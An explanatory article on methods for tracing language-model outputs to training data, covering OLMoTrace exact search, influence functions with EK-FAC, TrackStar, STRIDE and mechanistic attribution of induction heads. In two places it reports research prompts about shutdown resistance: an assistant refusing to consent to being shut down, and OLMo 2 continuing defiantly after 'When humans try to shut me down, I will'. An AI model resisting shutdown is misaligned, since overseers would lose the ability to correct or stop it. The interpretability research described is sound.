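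BM25 ranks the documents that the exact search returns. Its query combines the user's prompt and the model's answer, and it scores each document on about 500 tokens around the match. BM25 ignores word order, so it complements the exact search. If an answer about a Seattle landmark contains a stock phrase, the exact search may return a page about Seattle and a page about car insurance that both use it, and BM25 will put the Seattle page first.

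### Speed and relevance

Liu, Blanton and colleagues timed the tool on 98 conversations between Ai2 staff and OLMo models. The answers averaged 458 tokens. Finding the spans and retrieving the documents took an average of 4.46 seconds, not including merging and ranking.

Disk reads take up most of the time. Each token of the answer requires about 40 comparisons, and each comparison requires two reads, one to get a position from the array and one to get the text at that position. Ai2 splits the index into 12 parts and searches each one, which makes 960 reads per token. The disks can handle 80,000 reads a second, so an answer of 100 tokens would take 1.2 seconds. An answer of 458 tokens would take 5.5 seconds, a little longer than the measured average.

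A human expert scored the relevance of the first five documents that an early version of the tool returned for each conversation, from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. Liu, Blanton and colleagues then switched to GPT-4o as the judge. Its scores for the same version were slightly lower and had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the expert's. The team used GPT-4o's scores to tune the settings, and the final version averaged 1.82 for the first document and 1.50 for the top five.

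These scores may be slightly inflated, because Liu, Blanton and colleagues chose the settings that raised them. Even so, only 63% of the first documents listed for each conversation scored 2 or 3. The rest were on a different topic or only loosely related. The scores also measure only topic, so a document that scores 3 may have had no effect on the answer.

### The case studies

Liu, Blanton and colleagues suggest three uses for the tool, with an example of each. The first is checking facts. When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found documents with the same words. The user can open each document, see which website it came from and decide whether to trust it. Finding a claim on several websites doesn't prove it's true, though, because they can easily repeat the same mistake.

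In the second example, a story in the style of Tolkien, the model's phrase "I'm going on an adventure" matched a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. Bilbo Baggins shouts this line in the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, and fans have quoted it widely since. The model could have learned the phrase from the fan fiction, but there's no particular reason to think it learned it there rather than elsewhere.

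The third example is a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, which the model answered correctly. One step in its working was

$$\binom{10}{4} = \frac{10!}{4!\,(10-4)!} = 210$$

and the tool found the same expression in the post-training data. Ai2 comments that the model "could have easily learned it through memorization". It could also have learned the general method from other examples and applied it here. A researcher could test this by asking for binomial coefficients that never occur in the training data. If the model gets those right as well, memorisation is not needed to explain the 210.

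Ai2's guide describes a fourth case, which is the most convincing. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data stopped in December 2022. The tool matched the answer to post-training examples in which an assistant gave that date. The post-training examples are a likely cause because the wording is specific, the date is wrong for this model, and the pretraining data does not readily explain it. Ai2 then removed text containing cutoff dates from the post-training data of the 32-billion-parameter model. That is close to a causal test, but a proper one would retrain the 13-billion-parameter model without those examples and ask it the same question.

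### What a match shows

A verbatim match proves that the words were in the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to interpret the matching documents "as having a causal effect on the LM output", or as evidence that the output is true. Yet they justify the method with the rule of thumb that documents sharing wording with an output are likely to have influenced it. Influence functions estimate that influence more directly, but the researchers think they require too much computation for trillions of tokens.

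The rule of thumb is more reliable for longer matches. If a model recites three verses of an obscure poem, it must have learned them from a copy of the poem. Short matches are much weaker evidence, because they are common even in text that nobody copied. Liu, Min and colleagues checked this by comparing human-written documents from the Pile, the corpus used to train the Pythia models, with a separate part of the Pile. They first removed any documents from that part that overlapped heavily with the ones they were testing. At a typical point in the tested documents, the preceding six tokens also appeared in sequence somewhere in the other part. That part had 360 billion tokens, and a corpus more than ten times larger will contain longer coincidental matches.

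Exact search also misses any source that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) demonstrates this using code with renamed variables and functions. The code still does the same thing, but each new name breaks the match. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points below another tracing method, HST, on a measure of how high the true source ranks, because the long snippets had broken up into short pieces that many unrelated files shared.

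Facts are even harder to match, because a model may learn one from many different wordings. If a corpus contains "Warsaw-born Marie Curie", "Curie, a native of Warsaw" and "she left Warsaw for Paris in 1891", a model could learn to write "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" without having seen that sentence. Liu, Min and colleagues found a sign of this when they used infini-gram to predict text. Their method finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the corpus and predicts whatever came next there. It predicted 47% of tokens correctly and was good at finishing names and set phrases, but it was poor at recalling facts, such as which name should come next. Infini-gram can also search for documents that contain both "Curie" and "Warsaw" in any wording, and researchers use such indexes to count how often a corpus mentions a fact.

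A sentence that isn't highlighted may well be in the training data, because OLMoTrace discards most of the matches it finds. The list of documents also doesn't show when the model trained on them. Ai2 left mid-training sources out of the index if they were already in the pretraining data, so a document listed under pretraining may have been used again in mid-training.

### Olmo 3 and newer web crawls

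OLMoTrace also covers Olmo 3. When Ai2 announced those models in November 2025, it promised that users could see "not only what the model is doing, but why", a much stronger claim than Liu, Blanton and colleagues make for the tool.

Software developer Simon Willison described a less impressive result in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (2025). He asked the 32-billion-parameter Think model for a short biography of himself. The biography contained two false claims, that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and that he worked at Anthropic. When he then opened OLMoTrace, none of the documents it returned were about him. One match was "societal implications of technology, emphasizing the", and another was "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", from a page about a different man.

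This is roughly what to expect from the method. The padding in a biography matches easily because thousands of other biographies use the same phrases, but a false claim that a model has put together from separate pieces may have no verbatim source. The tool is therefore likely to help least with invented facts, unless they were already in the training data, like the August 2023 date. Invented facts are among the things users most want explained.

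Researchers can also search the indexes directly. Infini-gram's *API Endpoint* offers free access to the index for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, so a script can look up thousands of phrases without OLMoTrace's filters. A successor, described in infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*, adds newer web crawls, including one from January 2025.

### The study of reused book text

The best-known recent use of infini-gram is in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-writing detector on 14,419 self-published novels on Amazon. They selected the 200 highest-earning books with more than a quarter of their text flagged and the 200 highest-earning books with none flagged, then measured how much of each book's text consisted of rare expressions from other books.

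Chakrabarty and colleagues counted an expression as rare if it had at least five words, occurred in no more than five volumes on Google Books, and did not occur in infini-gram's 4.7-trillion-token snapshot of the web. OLMoTrace uses infini-gram to find matches, whereas they used it to rule out phrases that are common online and found their matches in Google Books.

Rare expressions made up 41.6% of the text in the AI-heavy bestsellers and 37.2% in the bestsellers with no detected AI text. The figure was 19.1% in 200 books that won or were nominated for literary prizes. Among the AI-heavy books, overlap was 7.6 percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in revenue. The other bestsellers showed no clear trend, though the difference between the two trends fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

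The gap between the two groups of bestsellers is real but small. The human-written ones reached 37.2%, so most of the overlap probably reflects how genre fiction is written. One of the rare expressions from the AI-heavy books was "my stomach flip-flopping like a fish out of water", which two romance novelists could easily come up with independently.

In November 2026, Ai2 cited the study as an example of open resources exposing "the reuse of human-written text". The evidence does not quite support that description because, as Chakrabarty and colleagues note, a distinctive expression is not necessarily human-written. Google Books may include earlier AI-written novels, and two novels from the same model could share phrases without either having copied a person. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy went further, writing in its summary of the study that "the degree of copying is high". Chakrabarty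 and colleagues say their measure captures overlap and cannot establish that a passage came from a particular book.

Chakrabarty goes further in Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026), arguing that if a phrase is absent from the web snapshot and occurs in very few books, "one can say with some confidence that it was taken from books". He is more cautious about a prize-winning short story that readers had accused of being machine-written. His group found that its phrase "sour tang of fermenting" matched part of a line on a fan-fiction site, and he calls such finds "circumstantial evidence" to consider alongside a detector's score. A single four-word match is weak even as circumstantial evidence, because unrelated texts often share phrases of that length.

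Searching the training data of the models that wrote these novels would partly answer the question by showing whether the data included the books with the matching phrases, and whether the phrases also occurred in other training documents. But the novels contain no mention of AI use, let alone of which model their authors used. If it was a commercial model with unpublished training data, only its developer could run the search.

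## How is the influence of one training document estimated?

Influence functions estimate, without retraining the model, how much the probability of an answer would change if one document had counted for slightly more or less during training. A text search can find documents that share words with the answer, but it cannot measure their effect on it. The statistician Frank Hampel introduced influence functions in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017.

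The method requires the model's weights and the text of the candidate documents. The calculation works just as well for a document the model never trained on, in which case the score estimates the effect of adding it. A high score therefore does not prove that a document was in the training data.

### Giving one document more weight

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the training text. Take a model with a single parameter $\theta$ and $N$ training documents. Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the loss on document $i$ and $A(\theta)$ the average of all $N$ losses. Now give document $m$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises

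$$J(\theta,\epsilon) = A(\theta) + \epsilon\,L_m(\theta), \qquad A(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i(\theta)$$

With $\epsilon = 0$ this is ordinary training, and the best parameter is $\theta^*$. Setting $\epsilon = 1/N$ adds a second copy of the document, and setting $\epsilon = -1/N$ deletes the document.

At the lowest point of a smooth curve the slope is zero. For each value of $\epsilon$, the best parameter $\theta(\epsilon)$ therefore satisfies

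$$A'(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,L_m'(\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$, using the chain rule and the product rule, gives

$$A''(\theta)\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + L_m'(\theta) + \epsilon\,L_m''(\theta)\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = 0$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ the last term disappears, which leaves

$$\left.\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -\frac{L_m'(\theta^*)}{A''(\theta^*)}$$

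The numerator is the slope of the document's own loss, so a document that the model already predicts as well as it can has no influence. The denominator is the curvature of the average loss. If the average loss rises steeply on either side of $\theta^*$, one document can't move the parameter far.

The last step goes from the parameter to the quantity of interest, $f(\theta)$, which might be the log-probability of an answer. By the chain rule,

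$$\left.\frac{df}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -\frac{f'(\theta^*)\,L_m'(\theta^*)}{A''(\theta^*)}$$

Multiplying this by $-1/N$ estimates the effect of deleting the document. The quantity $f$ can be any smooth function of the parameters, such as the strength of a single attention head. Some researchers use the loss on a test question instead of the log-probability, which reverses the sign. A helpful document then has a negative score because extra weight on it lowers the loss (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*).

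### A check against actual removal

Suppose 1,000 training documents contain the words "the ferry", followed by "left" in 800 of them and "sank" in the other 200. A model with one parameter predicts "left" with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and "sank" with probability $1-p$. Its loss on a document is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the word that occurred. The average loss is lowest when $p = 0.8$.

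To estimate the effect of deleting one "sank" document, we need the slope of the loss on that document, which is $p$, or 0.8, and the curvature of the average loss, which is $p(1-p)$, or 0.16. The document's influence on the parameter is $-0.8/0.16 = -5$, so deleting it changes the parameter by $-5 \times (-1/1000) = 0.005$. The probability $p$ changes by 0.16 for each unit of $\theta$, so it should rise by 0.0008, from 0.8 to 0.8008. This is almost exactly what a model trained on the remaining 999 documents would settle at, which is 800/999, or about 0.800801.

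The estimate is much worse for large groups. By the same formula, deleting one "left" document lowers $p$ by 0.0002. Over all 800 "left" documents, this adds up to a predicted fall of 0.16, to 0.64, but a model trained only on the 200 "sank" documents would give "left" a probability of zero. Each "left" document has a small score because the others would make up for its loss. Influence functions therefore underestimate the combined effect of redundant documents, as does removing them one at a time.

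### The inverse Hessian and EK-FAC

In a model with billions of parameters, the slope $L_m'$ becomes the gradient $\nabla L_m$, a list with one slope per parameter. The curvature becomes the Hessian $\mathbf{H}$, a square table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every parameter. Dividing by the curvature becomes multiplying by the inverse of this table:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(m) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top}\,\mathbf{H}^{-1}\,\nabla L_m(\theta^*)$$

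The inverse Hessian $\mathbf{H}^{-1}$ gives more weight to directions in which the average loss is flat than to those in which it is steep, because a small push moves the parameters farther in a flat direction. Without $\mathbf{H}^{-1}$, the formula would only compare two gradients to determine whether a training step on the document would raise or lower $f$.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian would have 49 billion billion entries and take up about 100 million terabytes at two bytes each. It may also have no usable inverse, because developers stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point, and the loss can still curve downwards in some directions where they stop. Researchers therefore replace $\mathbf{H}$ with the Gauss-Newton Hessian $\mathbf{G}$, which leaves out the part of the curvature that can be negative, and add a small constant $\lambda$ along its diagonal.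 The resulting matrix always has an inverse, but is as large as $\mathbf{H}$.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes the inverse Hessian practical to approximate. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used it in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models previously studied this way were image models with 300 million parameters.

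EK-FAC first treats the layers as independent, which sets every entry linking two layers to zero. It then replaces each layer's table with two smaller ones, one for the inputs and one for the outputs. The gradient of a weight is the activation at its input multiplied by the slope at its output, so if activations and slopes vary independently, the two smaller tables are enough to describe the layer. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, each has about 17 million entries, compared with 281 trillion in the full table.

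The small tables also yield a set of directions, their eigenvectors, along which the curvature can be treated separately. Activations and slopes are not really independent, so the curvature the tables imply along each direction is inaccurate. EK-FAC corrects it by measuring how much actual gradients vary along that direction. The inverse is then

$$(\mathbf{G}+\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{v} \approx \mathbf{Q}\,(\mathbf{\Lambda}+\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\,\mathbf{Q}^{\top}\mathbf{v}$$

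where $\mathbf{Q}$ holds the directions and $\mathbf{\Lambda}$ the measured curvatures. Reading from the right, the formula re-expresses a gradient $\mathbf{v}$ in terms of these directions, divides each component by its curvature plus $\lambda$, and converts the result back. It is the division by 0.16 from the ferry example, repeated for every direction.

An older algorithm, LiSSA, approximates the same inverse by repeatedly correcting an estimate. It often takes thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate and far faster, partly because its tables are computed only once per model.

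### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues did this work at Anthropic, using the company's own models and unpublished data. One test case was a dialogue in which an assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings with the dialogue, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its subject; one was about Anglican bishops in America after the Revolution.

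For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. Another described a man close to death in a desert. These passages shared the dialogue's theme but few of its words. The researchers found a similar shift towards abstract connections in programming, mathematics and text in other languages.

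They also found that influence was spread over many passages, so typical answers did not seem to come from memorising a handful of them. A passage had influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. "The capital of France is Paris" should therefore help a model complete "The capital of France is", while "Paris is the capital of France" should contribute almost nothing.

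The researchers searched only part of the corpus and calculated influence only through the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, leaving out attention. They also scored pretraining passages against the pretrained model, although the refusal came from a fine-tuned assistant. Most importantly for tracing circuits, they expected influence functions to miss "the formation of complex circuits", because the calculation describes small changes around the finished model.

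### Procedures behind arithmetic

Influence scores can help show whether a model answers a mathematics question by recalling the answer or by applying a method. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues tested this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), using two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to rank a sample of 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. In a typical reasoning question, the model had to calculate (7 − 4) × 7 step by step. Others involved the slope of a line or a simple equation.

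For the 7-billion-parameter model, the 500 documents ranked most influential contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Sampled documents outside the top 500 did contain answers to steps in at least 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

Text that demonstrated a method ranked highly for reasoning questions. Documents that gave the formula for a slope, or implemented it in code, were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that was influential for one slope question also tended to be influential for others with different numbers. Most of the factual questions showed no such pattern, and neither did most of the control questions, which looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. However, Ruis and colleagues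 thought that some of the correlation between questions came from shared formatting.

The main objection is that the sample may have missed the most influential documents. If the models had learned arithmetic from a few rare worked answers, a small sample would probably not include them, and more general documents would rank highest instead. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the top documents are clearly relevant and a model probably doesn't need rare sources to learn to subtract small numbers. They also checked the method by removing high-scoring examples and retraining, which lowered accuracy more than removing random examples did. But that test used fine-tuning data, so it supports EK-FAC in general more than the conclusions about pretraining.

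Outside researchers cannot repeat the ranking because the training corpus is private. Cohere did release the weights of a later version of the larger model, and the team published some of the influential documents.

### Documents that contain a fact and documents that affect the answer

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoided the sampling problem by scoring an entire corpus. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of web text with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. They then looked for the sources of 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located.

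TrackStar compresses the gradient of each passage to 65,536 numbers, corrects it for the curvature of the loss and scales it to length one. The scaling keeps long, irrelevant passages with large gradients from dominating the results. The score is the dot product of the compressed gradients of the passage and the question.

Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25, the word-matching formula that OLMoTrace uses to sort documents, and with Gecko, a model that compares texts by meaning. They scored each method by the position of the first retrieved passage that contained the fact, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. They also trained the finished 8-billion-parameter model for one extra step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

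| Method | Rank score for passages containing the fact | Average rise in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11 |

BM25 was twice as good at finding passages that contained the fact, but TrackStar's passages had two and a half times the effect on the answer. In a separate test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, one extra training step on a sentence known to contain the fact raised the probability of the answer by only 0.52 percentage points, compared with 0.90 for a sentence chosen by TrackStar.

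Many of the influential passages seemed to support a guess. When the model correctly completed a sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the most influential passage was about Alemayehu Mariam, a professor in California. The model may have associated the name Alemayehu with Ethiopia without having learned anything about Shumye. When the model had to name a Dutchman's native language, the top passage mentioned that he was born in Amsterdam. Some results were noise, such as when the top passage for Cadillac's founding in Detroit was an advertisement for a comics podcast.

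The second measure, however, favors TrackStar over text matching, because TrackStar uses the finished model's gradients, which also determine the effect of one extra training step. A passage from which the model learned a fact early in training may have little effect on it by the end. Chang and colleagues suspect this happens with very common facts, for which TrackStar found fewer passages containing the fact. The experiment therefore shows that a passage containing a fact often has little further effect on the finished model, but it doesn't show that the model learned the fact from somewhere else.

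The two kinds of passage overlapped more as the models grew and trained for longer. Models larger than these may rely more on documents that contain the fact.

### The study of Olmo 3's social reasoning

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) looked for the kinds of pretraining text that support social reasoning, such as working out what someone feels or intends. Unlike the studies at Anthropic and Cohere, theirs used a public model, Olmo 3, and public data. Most of the team worked at universities and non-profit groups. In November 2026, Ai2 cited the study as an example of open resources revealing the "origins of model reasoning".

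The researchers compared four sets of multiple-choice questions. SocialIQA tests reasoning about social situations, ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning, and two parts of MMLU test knowledge of the social sciences and of science and technology. A classifier sorted the documents in Dolma 3 by 24 topics and 24 formats, which gave 576 categories. From each category that had enough documents, they took 10,000, or 5.68 million in all, and scored them with TrackStar. Scores for single documents were too noisy to interpret, so the researchers averaged them within each category.

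SocialIQA's pattern of influence across the categories had a correlation of at most 0.22 with that of any other test, while the patterns for the other three tests had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with each other. The category that most supported SocialIQA was literary text in the format of customer support, and writing with a lot of dialogue was influential in general.

An average per category can be misleading because the largest category in Dolma 3 is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest. A small category with a high average may have contributed less in total than a huge one with a lower average. The result for the top category also depends partly on how the scores are calculated. That category counted slightly against ARC-Challenge in the main analysis, but strongly in favour when the researchers weighted the scores by whether the model answered correctly.

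The researchers then tested the scores with unlearning, extra training that makes a model forget chosen text. In each topic, they had Olmo 3 unlearn either the most influential documents or random ones. Unlearning the influential documents lowered SocialIQA accuracy by 1.6 percentage points more than unlearning random ones. The difference was 0.2 points or less for the two MMLU tests, and for ARC-Challenge, unlearning the random documents lowered accuracy slightly more.

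These results support the method for one of four tests. They are also weaker evidence about origins than Ai2's description implies, because unlearning changes a finished model. Unlearning can show that the model's social reasoning depends on what it learned from such text, but not that the ability would not have formed without it. In a revised abstract, Matlin and colleagues add that the unlearning effect held for two other open models, Comma and DCLM-Baseline, although the map of influential categories differed between corpora. The project's website still listed both results as pending.

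According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace* (2026), the researchers could only have answered their question with a fully open model. Outsiders need one because they would otherwise not know whether the model had trained on the documents they scored. But the developer of a closed model could run the same analysis, as the work at Cohere shows.

### The cost of scoring a whole corpus

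Computing a document's gradient takes about as much compute as training on it. Ruis and colleagues point out that ranking an entire corpus for a single question therefore takes about as much compute as pretraining the model. To share this work across questions, they scored 80 in one pass over their sample. They could not score many more at once because each question's gradient is as large as the model and all of these gradients have to stay in memory.

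TrackStar's compression makes it possible to compute the gradients once and save them for later questions, but the storage is considerable. The index for C4 takes up 87 terabytes, or about 540 bytes per token, compared with 7 bytes for an infini-gram index. At that rate, the 5.93 trillion tokens of the Dolma 3 mix would need about 3,200 terabytes, on top of the computation for a full pass through the corpus. Most researchers score a sample instead:

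| Study | Largest model | Text scored | Questions | Who had the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 52B | Part of the corpus | Fewer than 100 | Anthropic |
| Ruis and colleagues | 35B | 5 million documents | 80 | Cohere |
| Chang and colleagues | 8B | All 365 million passages | 5,415 | Anyone (C4 is public) |
| Matlin and colleagues | 7B | 5.68 million of 1.26 billion documents | About 17,000 | Anyone (Dolma 3 is public) |

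A sample of the training corpus is adequate for questions about types of text, such as whether code matters for arithmetic, but nearly useless for finding a particular source. A random 0.2% sample has a 99.8% chance of missing a document that occurs only once.

Grosse and colleagues also tried calculating influence only for passages that shared distinctive words with the question. This takes little computation, but it favours passages that a text search could have found and may exclude the thematic connections that larger models seem to make.

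### How reliable are the scores?

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reaches it, but neither is true of a language model. Samyadeep Basu, Phil Pope and Soheil Feizi found that influence scores for neural networks often disagreed with the results of actual retraining. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested the scores on several language-model tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They attribute this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the definition of influence itself. A document can shift a model's parameters considerably without changing its behaviour much, and the reverse is also possible.

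Juhan Bae and colleagues responded to the earlier criticism in 2022 by asking what the scores do measure. They traced most of the error to the two false assumptions and showed that the formula is a good approximation to a different quantity, which they called the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the finished parameters $\theta^s$ and finds the parameters that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta,\theta^s) + \epsilon\,L_m(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

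where $D_i$ measures how far the model's predictions on document $i$ have moved from those of the finished model. The solution is the finished model after a small edit that gives document $m$ more weight and changes as little else as possible. It is well defined even if training stopped early and there are many low points.

This reply keeps the mathematics valid, but it only partly serves the original aim. Someone tracing a feature to its source wants to know what training without the document would have produced, and a small edit at the end of training may have a quite different effect. Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against Bae's quantity but left open how well that quantity reflects what happens during training.

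Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, also question the comparison with retraining. Two training runs on identical data produce different models, because the initial weights and the order of the batches are random. If a researcher retrains once without a document and the model's answer changes, the change may be due to chance. The proper comparison is between many runs with the document and many without. In a small regression example, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another hardly moved the average but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. A method that measures only averages would miss the effect of the second data point.

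They also prove a result that supports influence functions. Unrolled differentiation, which is more exact but takes more computation, follows a document's effect through every step of training. Under certain assumptions, its results approach those of influence functions as training gets longer, even if the loss has many low points. The experiments used small networks and datasets, such as images of handwritten digits, so they don't show how well this works for a language model.

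*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) describes a third approach, which avoids gradients with respect to the model's parameters. The method assigns each training example to several random, overlapping subsets. For each subset, it learns a small adjustment to the model's activations that improves predictions on that subset and leaves other predictions mostly unchanged. It then applies each adjustment to a test question and measures how much it helps. If the adjustments for subsets 3, 17 and 40 all help, and one document belongs to all three, that document probably accounts for much of the improvement.

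STRIDE treats each measurement as the sum of the influences of the documents in that subset and looks for a solution in which most influences are zero. This lets it estimate the influence of 11.4 million examples from 1,000 measurements, provided that only about 50 of the examples matter for a given question. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the finding by Grosse and colleagues that influence is spread over many passages, but Dagli and colleagues report that in their datasets it was concentrated in a small fraction of the examples. They also describe the adjustments as grounded in retraining, but the procedure for training them uses no retrained models.

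To compare methods, they checked how well each one's scores predicted the effect of training on different subsets of the data. A perfect method would have a correlation of 1. These are the results for their largest model, with 1.38 billion parameters:

| Method | How it scores documents | Correlation | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Adjustments to activations | 0.167 | 9.9 |
| GTE | Similarity of meaning | 0.128 | 3.0 |
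| LoGRA | Compressed gradients | 0.114 | 52.3 (estimated) |
| TF-IDF | Shared distinctive words | 0.089 | 8.3 |

STRIDE scored highest, but its best correlation at any model size was only 0.179. LoGRA, an influence-function method, scored slightly lower than GTE, which compares texts without using the language model. Scores varied widely between questions, so the order of the methods is less informative than how low all the correlations are. Individual documents that such methods rank near the top are leads to investigate.

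One of STRIDE's examples shows how hard a single result can be to judge. When Dagli and colleagues gave OLMo 2 the opening "When humans try to shut me down, I will", the model continued defiantly. The highest-scoring training text was legal advice to US federal contractors on preparing for a government shutdown. It seems a much less plausible source than the scene with Hal, but plausibility is a poor test because influential documents can look unrelated to the answer. Retraining the models without the passage in question could settle either case, but it would be too expensive for models of this size.

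## Can a feature or circuit itself be traced to documents?

An influence function can score training text by its effect on part of a model, such as a single attention head, instead of its effect on an answer. Chen and colleagues call this Mechanistic Data Attribution (MDA). They checked the scores by retraining small models, which takes too much compute for most larger ones.

### From an answer to an attention head

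MDA requires three choices for each unit, meaning the head, neuron or feature under study:

- A metric finds the unit and shows when it forms. For induction heads, Chen and colleagues took a random string of 8 to 20 tokens and repeated it once. They then measured how much attention each token in the second copy paid to the token that came next in the first copy.
- A set of parameters defines the unit. An induction head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens the head attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what information it carries forward.
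- A probe measures how well the unit works, in a form that has a gradient.

The probe for induction heads also uses repeated random text, which a model can't predict from its knowledge of language. Take the string "plum gate nine plum gate nine". At the second "plum", the head should copy "gate". The head's output at that position is a vector $\mathbf{r}_t$, and the model's final layer has a vector $\mathbf{u}_y$ for each token $y$ in the vocabulary. Their dot product is the amount that the head directly adds to the score of that token. The probe sums this over every position $t$ with a token $y_t$ to copy, and averages over $n$ strings:

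$$f_{\text{probe}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{strings}}\;\sum_{t}\,\mathbf{r}_t\cdot\mathbf{u}_{y_t}$$

In the influence formula, MDA replaces the answer with this probe and restricts both gradients and the curvature to the unit's own parameters, $\phi$:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{unit}}(m) = -\nabla_{\phi} f_{\text{probe}}(\theta)^{\top}\,\mathbf{H}_{\phi}^{-1}\,\nabla_{\phi} L_m(\theta)$$

A training sample $m$ has a high score if giving it slightly more weight in training would make the head copy better. Computing scores for one head takes much less computation than for the whole model, because a head in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model has only about 16,000 parameters. Chen and colleagues used EK-FAC to approximate the curvature. They treated the query and key matrices as one block, because attention depends on the two together, and added the scores for the value and output matrices separately.

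The metric determines which head the researchers score and when in training they score it, although it doesn't appear in the formula. Grosse and colleagues warned that scores for a finished model may miss how a circuit formed, but Chen and colleagues calculated theirs at checkpoints from when the heads were forming. The heads formed within the first 2,000 training steps, less than 2% of Pythia's full run, and a head's score rose from a background level of about 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5.

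EleutherAI's public checkpoints are too far apart to follow such a quick change. Chen and colleagues therefore retrained the four smallest Pythia models with the original settings, data order and random seeds, saving checkpoints more often. They could not have done this with the released weights and checkpoints alone.

### Retraining with the text removed or duplicated

For each model, Chen and colleagues scored every training sample from the chosen period so they wouldn't miss rare but important text. A sample is a sequence of 2,048 tokens and may contain parts of several documents.

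| Model | Training steps scored | Samples scored | Samples duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1,000 to 1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 (9.8%) |
| 31M | 0 to 1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 (9.8%) |
| 70M | 0 to 999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 (9.8%) |
| 160M | 0 to 799 | 819,200 | 100,000 (12.2%) |

They deleted a sample by masking its gradient, so that it did not update the model. For the largest model they deleted 80,000 samples, which kept the test within their own 10% limit. They duplicated samples by inserting extra copies at one point in training, such as step 900 for the smallest model. As controls, they deleted or inserted the same number of random samples.

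Deleting the high-scoring samples delayed or weakened the induction heads during this period, while deleting random samples had almost no effect. Duplicating the high-scoring samples made the heads form sooner than duplicating random ones did. The results were similar for previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. For those heads, Chen and colleagues scored only the query and key matrices and used the attention paid to the preceding token in random text as the probe.

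Random samples are a fairly weak control, because almost any repetitive text might help a model learn to copy. Chen and colleagues therefore also inserted samples that had the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens as those selected by MDA, and were similar in entropy and domain. The MDA samples still had the largest effect. A simpler probe, which measured where the head attended but not what it copied, picked less effective samples.

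They also checked that the metric reflects real copying. When they switched off an induction head in the smallest model, the score of the correct next token fell. The size of this fall changed in the same way as the attention metric, both over training and in response to deletion and duplication.

These are among the best causal results so far on which text shapes a component of a language model, but they apply to very large groups of text. A group of 100,000 samples contains about 200 million tokens, and the experiments don't show whether any single document in it made a difference.

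### Why repetitive text scores highest

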